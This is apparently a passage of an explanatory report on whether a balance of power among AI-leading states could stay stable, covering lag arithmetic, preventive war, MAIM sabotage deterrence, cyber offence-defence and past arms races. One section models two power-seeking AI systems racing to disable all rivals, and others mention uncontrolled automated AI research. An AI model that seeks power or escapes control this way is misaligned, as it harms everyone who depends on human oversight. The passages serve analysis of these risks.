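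Segal thinks mid-ranking countries such as India, Japan and South Korea would never catch up if AI systems could rapidly improve themselves and development still required enormous amounts of energy, chips and capital. China might be in the same position, since its share of new computing power is closer to theirs than to the United States' share.

### The arithmetic of a lead

In the earlier example of two racing states, a fixed lag of three months became a bigger gap in capability once progress sped up. If capability doubles every *D* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable. A six-month lead therefore makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year (2^(6/12)), and 4 times as capable if it doubles every three months (2^(6/3)).

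Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time it takes a skilled person. Open models are about 4.4 months behind closed models on this measure, and the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long.

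In Mozilla's data, open models are improving faster, with a doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. That seems optimistic, because Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

Progress may also accelerate. In one simple model, capability is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present and *T* is some future date. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. For example, capability doubles between 24 and 12 months before *T*, and doubles again between 12 and six months before. A follower *L* months behind on the same path has a capability proportional to 1/(*T* − *t* + *L*), so the leader is 1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*) times as capable.

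| Months before *T* | Ratio with a six-month lead | Ratio with a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 |

Halving the lead only delays the explosion in the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's. To keep the ratio constant, the follower would have to shorten its lag as fast as the doubling time shrinks, and some sources of lag, such as training runs and chip deliveries, are hard to speed up. The same lag produces a wider gap in capability when progress is faster, so if a balance of power does speed up progress, the balance becomes harder to maintain.

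Capability would be infinite at *T* in this model, so something must slow the growth before then. If capability levels off, the follower reaches the same level six months after the leader and the ratio returns to 1. A burst of very fast progress would therefore put the leader far ahead for several months, but not permanently. Parity could survive if the leader was unable or unwilling to do anything irreversible in that time.

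The ratios also depend on what one measures. A model that can handle tasks four times as long isn't necessarily four times as useful to an army. Countries can also be equally powerful without having equally capable AI. If a certain level of AI is enough to make a country too costly to conquer, a follower that has reached it is safe even when the leader's AI is many times more capable. But if every improvement in attack requires a matching improvement in defence, the follower remains in danger as long as it lags.

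### How long an attack takes

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model whether a leader could use its window. They imagine two AI systems that both seek power, one of which starts later by a lag *L*. The leader wants to disable all potential rivals as soon as it can, and the follower wants to have a defence ready by then. Both need the same time, *K*, to become capable of attack or defence. After that, the leader needs time *A* to plan and carry out its attack, and the follower needs time *D* to prepare its defence.

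The earliest attack comes at *K* + *A*, and the earliest defence at *L* + *K* + *D*. *K* cancels out, so the leader ends up alone if *A* < *L* + *D*, that is, if it can attack in less time than the follower's lag and preparations take together. The attacker has the advantage, because a follower who prepares a defence as fast as the leader prepares an attack still finishes later by *L* and loses.

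If the lag is about 60 days, the attack takes about six and the defence about three, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag is about 15 days, the attack takes about 30 and the defence still takes three, the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3 percent, given the modest uncertainty Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume about each number. They also describe someone who expects a lag of months and attacks that take days. The probabilities they assign to that view imply at least a 92 percent chance of a single winner.

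More developers would make it harder for the leader to pull away, because the runner-up would probably be closer behind. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think defence may also improve with investment, at least in computer security. If a program has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, there is a 90 percent chance that the attacker has found one the defender missed. If the defender finds and repairs nine of the ten, that chance falls to 10 percent.

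The speed of progress can still matter even though *K* cancels, because faster progress could make the leader much more capable by the time it attacks, which would shorten *A*. In the model, an attack is also assumed to always work if the victim has no defence ready, and a defence to always work once it exists. But real states have armies, and some have nuclear weapons, so part of their defence was ready before the race began.

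Raschka's measurement puts the lag in the inequality at 93 days. If the rival then needed, say, 30 days to prepare a defence, a leader that could disarm it in under 123 days would win. An attack that required two years of building new weapons would come too late. Current lags are therefore short relative to the time a conquest would take if it depended on factories, but long if it depended only on software.

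### From a lead to domination

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has asked whether one country could outgrow all the others combined. Suppose a country has a quarter of world output, AI raises its growth to 30 percent a year, and the rest of the world keeps growing at 3 percent. That country would pass half of world output in just under five years and 99 percent in about 24.5 years.

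That would require the rest of the world to go without the new technology for decades, which is hard to believe when AI models spread in months. If the others adopted it after one year and then grew just as fast, the leader's share would rise from 25 percent to about 30 percent and stay there. To pass half of world output during a one-year head start, the leader's economy would have to more than triple in that year. To dominate peacefully, the leader therefore needs either explosive growth or growth that keeps accelerating, which would make a fixed head start increasingly valuable.

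*Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. It is sensible to ask how this would happen, because AI capability helps a state only once it produces wealth, weapons or influence over other countries, each of which takes time and materials.

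Manufacturing is the clearest bottleneck. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and demand for chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Even if an AI system designed a much better chip in an afternoon, its owner would have to wait for a factory to produce it. Because the United States depends on Taiwan for chips, it doesn't fully control the basis of its lead. A disruption could still hurt China more, since Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

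Energy is another constraint. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will have about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2031, or 21 gigawatts. That implies a world total of roughly 420 gigawatts, not far below the average electricity consumption of the United States. The forecast is aggressive, but it indicates how much a country would have to build to pull away through data centres. Rivals could see most of that construction from space and would have years to respond.

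Deployment is slower still in many areas. A state that wanted to dominate the world by force would have to build many drones or missiles, move them into position, and persuade or replace the officers who would use them. In the accelerating model, a leader with a six-month lead is more than seven times as capable as its rival only in the last month before *T*, which is too little time to build an arms industry with present methods.

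These bottlenecks protect parity by slowing down the use of AI, so they also limit how much technological progress a balance could deliver. Robots that could build factories and power stations quickly would remove both the protection and the limit on progress. The hopeful claim holds only if physical industry speeds up enough to transform the economy but not so much that a few months' lead decides who rules it. That may be possible. A large economy growing at 30 percent a year would be changing faster than any economy of its size ever has, and by the calculation above, a one-year lead would still bring the leader only a modest gain in share.

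Software attacks largely avoid the bottlenecks, because once a model can find weaknesses in computer systems, its owner can run thousands of copies on existing chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 is six or seven months behind the best closed models at such work, so the leaders can presumably do more. A leader that shut down a rival's power grid and communications through software attacks would do enormous damage within days. To dominate that rival, it would also have to disable weapons that don't depend on civilian networks, including missiles on submarines at sea.

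## Whether rivals would deter one another or strike first

The missiles on those submarines matter because they could devastate an attacker even after a successful first strike. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing the other side that it would lose more than it gained. A state can deter by threatening punishment, as nuclear powers do, or by denial, which means making an attack unlikely to work. A balance among states with advanced AI needs one or the other, because parity does not protect against a state that decides to fight before parity disappears.

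War destroys things that both sides want, so rational governments would do better to divide whatever they are disputing in line with the war's likely result. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) gave essentially two reasons why they sometimes fail to do so. Governments hide or exaggerate their strength, which leads to miscalculation, and they can't always trust each other to keep a deal. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to superintelligence and treats the lack of trust as the greater danger.

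### Promises that a rising power can't keep

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 every year. Each values next year's prize at 0.9 times this year's, so getting the whole prize every year is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. A war would permanently settle who gets the prize and do damage worth 1 to each side. One state is in decline. It has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to it.

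If the declining state's chance of winning will drop to 20 percent next year, fighting then will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so the rising state will offer it terms worth 1. To prevent a war this year, the rising state can offer at most this year's entire prize, which is also worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to the declining state, which is less than war, so it attacks. If its chance will drop only to 45 percent, next year's terms will be worth 3.5. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, slightly more than war, and the two states can make a deal. The declining state attacks if its chance will fall below about 43 percent.

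The rising state would promise better terms for later years, since it would lose from a war too. But once it was stronger it would have every reason to break the promise, and no court could stop it. This commitment problem arises even though neither state in the example is mistaken about the other's strength or aims. The declining state attacks to escape the peace it would have to accept later, and Fearon stresses that it need not even expect an invasion. He cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

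A slow decline is much safer. If the chance of winning falls from 50 to 20 percent in six yearly steps of five points, the rising state can keep the peace by giving the declining one 85 percent of the prize in the first year, 80 percent in the second, and so on down to 60 percent in the sixth. After that it gives 10 percent a year. The declining state ends up as weak as in the first case, but it never gains by fighting.

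This is a problem for anyone who hopes a balance will also bring very fast progress. In the accelerating model described earlier, a leader with a six-month lead goes from twice its rival's capability to seven times in five months. Governments seldom renegotiate anything important in that time, so for them such a change would amount to a single step, though capability is not the same as the chance of winning a war.

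Nuclear weapons help by raising the cost of war, but in the example a moderate increase has little effect. If war costs each side 3 instead of 1, the dividing line moves only from 43 to 41 percent, because the higher cost also weakens the declining state's threats next year and so worsens the terms it can get. At a cost of 4, however, war now is worth only 1 to the declining state. The rising state can offer that much from this year's prize alone, so peace holds however far the balance is about to shift. A nuclear war would surely cost more than 40 percent of almost anything two states might contest. They should therefore stay at peace even through a drastic shift, unless one of them thinks its survival is at stake or finds a way to stop its rival that is much less costly than war.

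Even steady parity can be dangerous if it is expensive to maintain. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that a state may prefer one war to paying for deterrence forever. If the two states in the example stayed equal and split the prize, each would get 5 in total. Spending 0.15 a year to keep up with the other would cost each state 1.5 in total, leaving 3.5, less than the 4 each could expect from a war that ended the contest. An AI race that consumed a large share of national income could make war preferable in the same way, even if nobody pulled ahead.

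Some disputes are about sources of power. Powell shows that states can trade these peacefully if each concession shifts the balance only a little, but that bargaining can fail when one concession shifts it suddenly, as giving up a mountain pass might. Taiwan's chip factories seem to pose the same problem, because nobody could hand them over in small pieces. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

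A rising state can also protect itself by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European custom of "compensation" this way, since a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. By the same logic, a country with a growing lead in AI might share chips or models with its rival. There may be good reasons for American export controls, but they do the opposite and make the rival's expected decline steeper.

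Rendall and colleagues also mention that advanced AI could let governments bind themselves. Two states might, for instance, put a treaty under the control of an AI system that neither could alter. The rising state would then be unable to break its promise. But both governments would have to be certain that the system was aligned, and nobody can offer that certainty today.

### Hidden strength and the temptation to go first

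Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, the Japanese chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty, while Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win. Fearon explains that Japan had no good way to change the Russians' minds. They would not have believed mere announcements about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have helped them prepare.

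Hacking ability is an extreme case of this. To prove that it could shut down a rival's power grid, a state would have to reveal the flaws it planned to use, and the rival would fix them. AI is also harder to count than ships or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues note that tests of its abilities are often very inaccurate. One side might enter a confrontation unaware that the other had already broken into its systems. Even two equally strong states could then go to war, each expecting to win.

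An advantage to whoever attacks first makes peace harder to keep. Fearon compares two states in this position to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the whole prize is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and each state has a 65 percent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 35 percent chance if the other does. Striking first is then worth 0.55 to each state, and no division of the prize can give both that much. If war costs each side 0.2 instead, striking first is worth 0.45 and an even split keeps the peace. In general, no peaceful division can last if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the combined cost of war.

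Powell shows that this is another case of the commitment problem. A state that chooses to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to strike first, so power shifts suddenly in the opponent's favour. Fearon himself doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. He argues that they usually make other disputes harder to settle by narrowing the range of acceptable deals, and that this was true even in July 1914, when leaders had extreme views about the value of attacking first.

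Analysts disagree about whether AI would create such an advantage over a nuclear power. Some fear it could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create a missile defence that stops every missile. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon, writing in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. That seems plausible for submarines, since a navy that learns of a new detection method can change how its boats operate. But Rendall and colleagues add that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

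### The threat to sabotage a rival's AI

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed using states' fear of being overtaken to create stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states respond to any rival's bid for dominance through AI by sabotaging the project. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter states from making such a bid.

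A state might first spy on a rival's AI project, then secretly spoil its training runs, then openly attack its computers, and finally fire missiles at its data centres. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. That could quickly put one country far ahead. It could also produce a system that nobody controls, which would give even the country's allies a reason to object.

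The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, whereas MAIM is meant to wreck a rival's project before it succeeds. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of the Cold War. He argues that peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, and that MAIM would make readiness to strike first a permanent policy.

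For the threat to work, states must be able to see what their rivals are doing, agree roughly on which activities would provoke an attack, and leave their data centres open to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says this leaves a narrow range for security, which has to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but poor enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt the work. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few civilians.

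Physical conditions are currently fairly favourable to deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that their owners can't easily put them underground. Most companies' security is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

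### Objections and replies

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI advances in many small steps, and none of them may look serious enough to justify an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list this as one of seven differences from nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge number of AI systems doing research without people is a recognisable threshold, and that deterrence can work even when the threshold is somewhat vague. For example, American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

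The comparison makes MAIM look more workable than it is. Everyone would notice a national blackout, but the step from mostly automated to fully automated research would happen inside a company's computers, where it would be harder to see. Even Anthropic can only estimate how much of its research Claude leads, and a foreign intelligence service would know less.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states may misjudge their rivals' AI progress. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and is much easier to hide. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A state that watches the wrong signs may miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project, such as a new national cloud-computing service. Spying is also risky because a state that can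 monitor a rival's project could steal the technology and speed up its own.

If a government assesses its rival every month and each assessment has a 2 percent chance of wrongly finding a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70 percent. The government could demand stronger evidence before acting, but then it would miss more real bids. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspections and regular talks would reduce it. They are right that the danger exists anyway, but a false alarm does more damage between governments that have both prepared for sabotage and declared it legitimate.

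Rivals might also be unwilling or unable to carry out the threat. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American project. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, particularly while many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

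The RAND critics also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter even a state that believed it. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose, for example, that success is worth 10 to the state and a wrecked project is a loss of 1. If sabotage does no other harm, the bid is worth making unless the chance of sabotage is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. If sabotage would also start a confrontation that adds a loss of 9, that threshold falls to 50 percent. MAIM therefore deters a determined state only if sabotage is almost sure to succeed or the state fears the confrontation that would follow.

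Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful without stopping every bid. A state that wanted to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down. It might also choose less alarming research methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would at least know its intentions.

It is uncertain how much time rivals would have to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks automated research might reach superintelligence in days or weeks. They reply that most projections say months or years. Mazarr and his colleagues add that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals attack could probably prevent the attack. Rivals would then have to act early, when the evidence is weakest.

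Sabotage might also become routine rather than remain a threat. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. If the game is played only once, each country sabotages the other, even though their economies would grow fastest if neither did. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them more reason to hold back, and the paper's later models account for this.

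If MAIM works, it works by slowing everyone down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts that as an advantage, since no one would build superintelligence and the race would end. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a temporary arrangement, lasting some years until states can agree on something they can verify. MAIM fits poorly with the claim that a balance of power brings both stability and rapid progress, because it requires states to give up the fastest kind of progress.

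### Whether to protect the data centres

More recent RAND proposals give nearly the opposite advice for the same danger. Under Mazarr's plan, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would improve its intelligence about the other and keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, each would make itself hard to hurt by dispersing and fortifying its data centres, strengthening computer security, and preparing its society to cope with disruption. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want a more resilient American AI industry, and ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it.

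The promises alone would not achieve much. Fearon showed that a rival learns nothing from an announcement that requires no sacrifice if every government would make it, whatever its intentions. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem, and he treats them as a start.

Resilience is more promising, but its effect depends on what a state protects. In the example of the declining state, war came because that state's chance of winning was about to collapse. If it secured its missiles, power grid and communications, that chance would fall less and it would have less reason to attack. Fortifying data centres protects the rising state's project and leaves the declining state as frightened as before. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became immune to hacking and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat, which would be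 dangerously unstable. It would therefore be safer to strengthen the grid and nuclear forces before the data centres. Companies and governments have commercial reasons to protect the data centres first, since these hold their most valuable property.

This disagreement comes from different forecasts. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with many benefits taking years to appear. Hendrycks and colleagues think automated research could quickly open a decisive gap. In Fearon's model, each conclusion can follow from its forecast, because rivals have room to bargain when power shifts gradually but not when it shifts suddenly. Mazarr adds that neither government currently behaves as if a decisive moment were close, and Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence. That is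 reassuring for now, but it is weak evidence of how either government would behave if its rival's research became fully automated.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

The offence-defence balance describes how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend, for instance how much a defender must spend to stop an attack that costs a million dollars. When defence is easier, a state can fall some way behind and still be safe. In Fearon's terms, an advantage to the defender widens the range of peaceful deals. (He also points out that the phrase "offensive advantage" can be misleading. Weapons that make total victory and total defeat both more likely may discourage governments that care mostly about survival.)

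In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined what happens to this balance when both sides invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and software attacks, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. To see why, suppose that in the earlier example of a program with ten flaws, the attacker and the defender are equally good at searching, each finds flaws independently, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds.

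| Share of the flaws that each side finds | Chance that the attacker has at least one the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 61 percent |
| 50 percent | 94 percent |
| 90 percent | 61 percent |
| 99 percent | 9 percent |

Software is most at risk when attackers and defenders each find a moderate share of its flaws. If both find few, the attacker often has nothing to use, and if both find nearly all of them, the defender has usually repaired whatever the attacker discovers. Better AI improves both sides' searches, so it could make software less safe for a while before making it much safer.

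The last row of the table assumes that every repair reaches every user at once. If each repair has only a 90 percent chance of being in place when the attack comes, the attacker's chance of success in that row rises from 9 to 68 percent. Delays are worrying because a fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox in 2026 showed that AI can now exploit that information cheaply before users receive the update.

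Automated repair has made progress too. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. But somebody still has to test and install each repair, and hospitals, factories and power companies often run old software that they are afraid to change.

Open-weight models lag some months behind the leading closed models at hacking, so a company with one of these closed models can search important software for flaws and fix them before criminals get a comparable tool. This lead is less reassuring between states, because a government with early access to the best model could use those months to repair its own systems or to secretly collect flaws in its rival's. The rival can't see which it is doing. The lead may therefore help whoever is ahead rather than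 defenders in general.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to shift the balance towards defence. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) proposes "d/acc", in which the "d" stands mainly for defence and the "acc" for acceleration. He would speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over others. His examples include clean indoor air, early detection of epidemics, sturdier infrastructure, secure software, and tools for judging whether a claim is true. He argues that places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, have let people live more freely, and that technology could give everyone a similar advantage.

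Most of this programme would make a balance between states more stable. A country with secure networks and good protection against epidemics has less to fear from a rival's lead, and so less reason to attack early. Unlike MAIM, the programme needs no threats, and a state can begin without waiting for its rivals to agree. Its weakness is that replacing ventilation systems and old software takes many years, while a new method of attack can spread in days. Buterin granted in a follow-up essay in January 2025 that if superintelligence were only a few years away, speeding up defence might not be enough and the world might also have to slow down dangerous work.

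Missile defence is an exception. A country might sincerely want a shield against nuclear missiles for protection, but if the shield covered the whole country, it would also let that country attack without fear of retaliation. Its rivals would therefore have a reason to act before the shield was ready.

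## What past arms races show about stability

Before the First World War, some German admirals wanted to fight before their rivals' new weapons were ready. They expected Britain, France and Russia to have 57 modern capital ships by 1916 or 1917, against 44 for Germany and its allies. War began in 1914, after years of competition between the British and German navies. The United States and the Soviet Union later raced to build far more destructive weapons, but neither used them against the other.

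### The naval race before 1914

Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a fleet about two-thirds the size of Britain's. The historian Dirk Bönker explains in *The Making of a Naval Race* (1914-1918-online) that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted a fleet with a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, so that Britain would accept Germany as an equal world power. Tirpitz did not think Germany had to outbuild Britain to achieve this.

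By 1904 Germany had 24 battleships, finished or under construction, and Britain had 39, according to 1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*. Europe looked fairly stable. France and Russia had 39 battleships between them, the rival alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy had 34, and neither side feared that the other could overpower it. This parity depended on Britain staying neutral. Within three years Japan had destroyed most of Russia's fleet, Germany had tried to bully France over Morocco, and Britain had settled its old quarrels with France and Russia.

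In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought. It had ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines drove it at 21 knots instead of 18. It made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, and so eliminated much of the British lead. Britain had seven ships of the new kind by 1909, and Germany had five by the end of 1910.

Britain won the restarted race because it had more money to spend on ships. It could tax incomes and wealth, while the German government relied on consumption taxes, borrowed half the cost of its new dreadnoughts and had a much larger army to pay for. German shipbuilding budgets fell by 15 percent after 1911. By Bönker's count, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers (a faster type with less armour) in service or under construction in 1914, and Germany had 26.

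Talks failed to stop the naval race. In 1909 Germany offered to build more slowly if Britain first promised to stay neutral in a European war. Britain wanted the slowdown first and would not promise neutrality, since Germany might then defeat France and Russia. A visit to Berlin by the British war minister, Richard Haldane, in February 1912 ended in the same deadlock. Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance, because Britain wanted to keep a clear lead for less money. Any agreement it could accept would therefore have made German inferiority official, and Tirpitz was able to block such an agreement.

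Historians disagree about how much the naval race contributed to the war. 1914-1918-online's longer article argues that the race played a direct part by drawing Britain into what might have remained a continental war. Bönker says the race did not cause the decision to go to war, but he thinks Germany's defeat in it fed a panic among German leaders about their country's future. Without that panic, he believes, they would not have taken such risks in July 1914. Many historians of the Royal Navy now give the race less weight, because British planners also had to think about France, Russia and a worldwide empire.

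The buildup of armies may have mattered more than the buildup of navies. German army spending rose by 50 percent between 1912 and 1913, and Russia's nearly doubled between 1904 and 1913. Germany's leaders expected to be worse off in a few years both on land and at sea, which is when a preventive attack is most tempting.

Greece came close to such an attack in 1914. The Ottoman Empire had ordered two dreadnoughts that would arrive before the ships Greece ordered in reply, so the Greek prime minister and his chief of staff seriously considered striking first. Then the First World War broke out, and Britain seized the Ottoman ships for its own navy. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou think only this luck prevented a war between Greece and the Ottoman Empire.

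### The nuclear race

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how some Americans wanted to use this monopoly while it lasted. In 1947, a board that had evaluated the bomb tests at Bikini advised that the armed forces be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked this advice for the president's attention and did not argue against it. In August 1950, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, spoke publicly of "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards, General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview and lost his post.

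Preventive war never became official policy. President Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", and Gentile stresses the American ideal of never striking the first blow. But the atomic monopoly was also of limited military use. A military study in 1949 estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without breaking the public's will to fight, and planners expected Soviet troops to overrun much of western Europe. Truman's restraint is therefore weak evidence about what a government would do if it could disarm its rival quickly and with few losses.

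After 1949 the American arsenal grew to a peak of more than 31,000 warheads in the late 1960s, and the Soviet arsenal to more than 40,000 in the mid-1980s, according to the data website Voronoi. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world total reached about 70,300 in 1986.

Long before then, extra warheads had stopped adding much to either side's power. Both countries had secure second-strike forces, which could survive a surprise attack and devastate the attacker. If an attack destroys 95 percent of a country's 1,000 warheads, the country can still hit 50 cities. An enemy therefore gains little from having twice as many warheads. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no American president facing a real prospect of nuclear war believed dominance was achievable or safe. Both governments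 still kept looking for ways to escape their mutual vulnerability, and neither was ever sure that this vulnerability would last.

The peace also depended on luck. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the American official Paul Nitze, counts two genuine nuclear crises, over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962. During the Cuban crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships until another officer dissuaded him. In 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because a training exercise had entered the live system. In 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false.

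No nuclear war has happened in the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test. The chance of getting through 77 years without one would be about 93 percent if the annual risk were 0.1 percent, 46 percent if it were 1 percent, and only 2 percent if it were 5 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against an annual risk of 5 percent, but it can't show whether the risk was nearer to 1 percent or to the 0.1 percent that a balance meant to last for centuries would need.

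Serious arms talks began only in 1969. They went better than the naval talks, partly because the two sides were by then nearly equal and neither had to accept permanent second place. Agreements in 1972 capped missile numbers and tightly restricted missile defences, and later treaties reduced the arsenals. But Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, after the rivalry had ended.

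New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Russian officials said they would keep to the main limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. The world still has about 12,200 nuclear warheads, and the number available for military use is growing again.

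### What the races cost and produced

Britain's annual naval spending rose from £36.8 million in 1904 to £48.8 million in 1913, and Germany's more than doubled, from £10.7 million to £23.8 million. The money paid for faster ships, better range finders and central control of the guns. Much of the underlying technology, including precise machine tools and electrical equipment, came from wider industrial changes. 1914-1918-online treats the race as a product of those changes, so naval rivalry can't be credited with all the new technology in the ships.

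The nuclear race cost far more. *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 Brookings Institution study, estimated that the United States had spent nearly $5.5 trillion, in 1996 dollars, on nuclear weapons since 1940. The race produced long-range missiles and nuclear submarines, and the type of reactor used in the submarines later became the most common one in power stations.

The Cold War arms race also led to the space programme. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 on a rocket designed as a missile, and the United States landed people on the Moon in 1969. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion at the time. Apollo and the American missile programmes were among the first large buyers of integrated circuits, or computer chips, which they used in guidance computers. After the United States won, the government cut the budget and cancelled the last planned landings. Nobody returned to the Moon's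 surface for more than half a century after 1972. Rivalry brought rapid progress towards a goal that both governments cared about, but it did not sustain that progress after one of them reached it.

### Do arms races usually end in war?

Two races are too few to settle this, so political scientists have studied many more. In 1979 Michael Wallace found that war followed 23 of the 28 major-power disputes that came after an arms race, but only three of the other 71. Diehl (1983) tried to replicate this result in *Arms Races and Escalation*. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) compared several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes. Miller (2025) reproduces one main table from each study and adds a new count of confrontations between rival states.

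| Study | Disputes | War after an arms race | War without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82 percent) | 3 of 71 (4 percent) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23 percent) | 9 of 73 (12 percent) |
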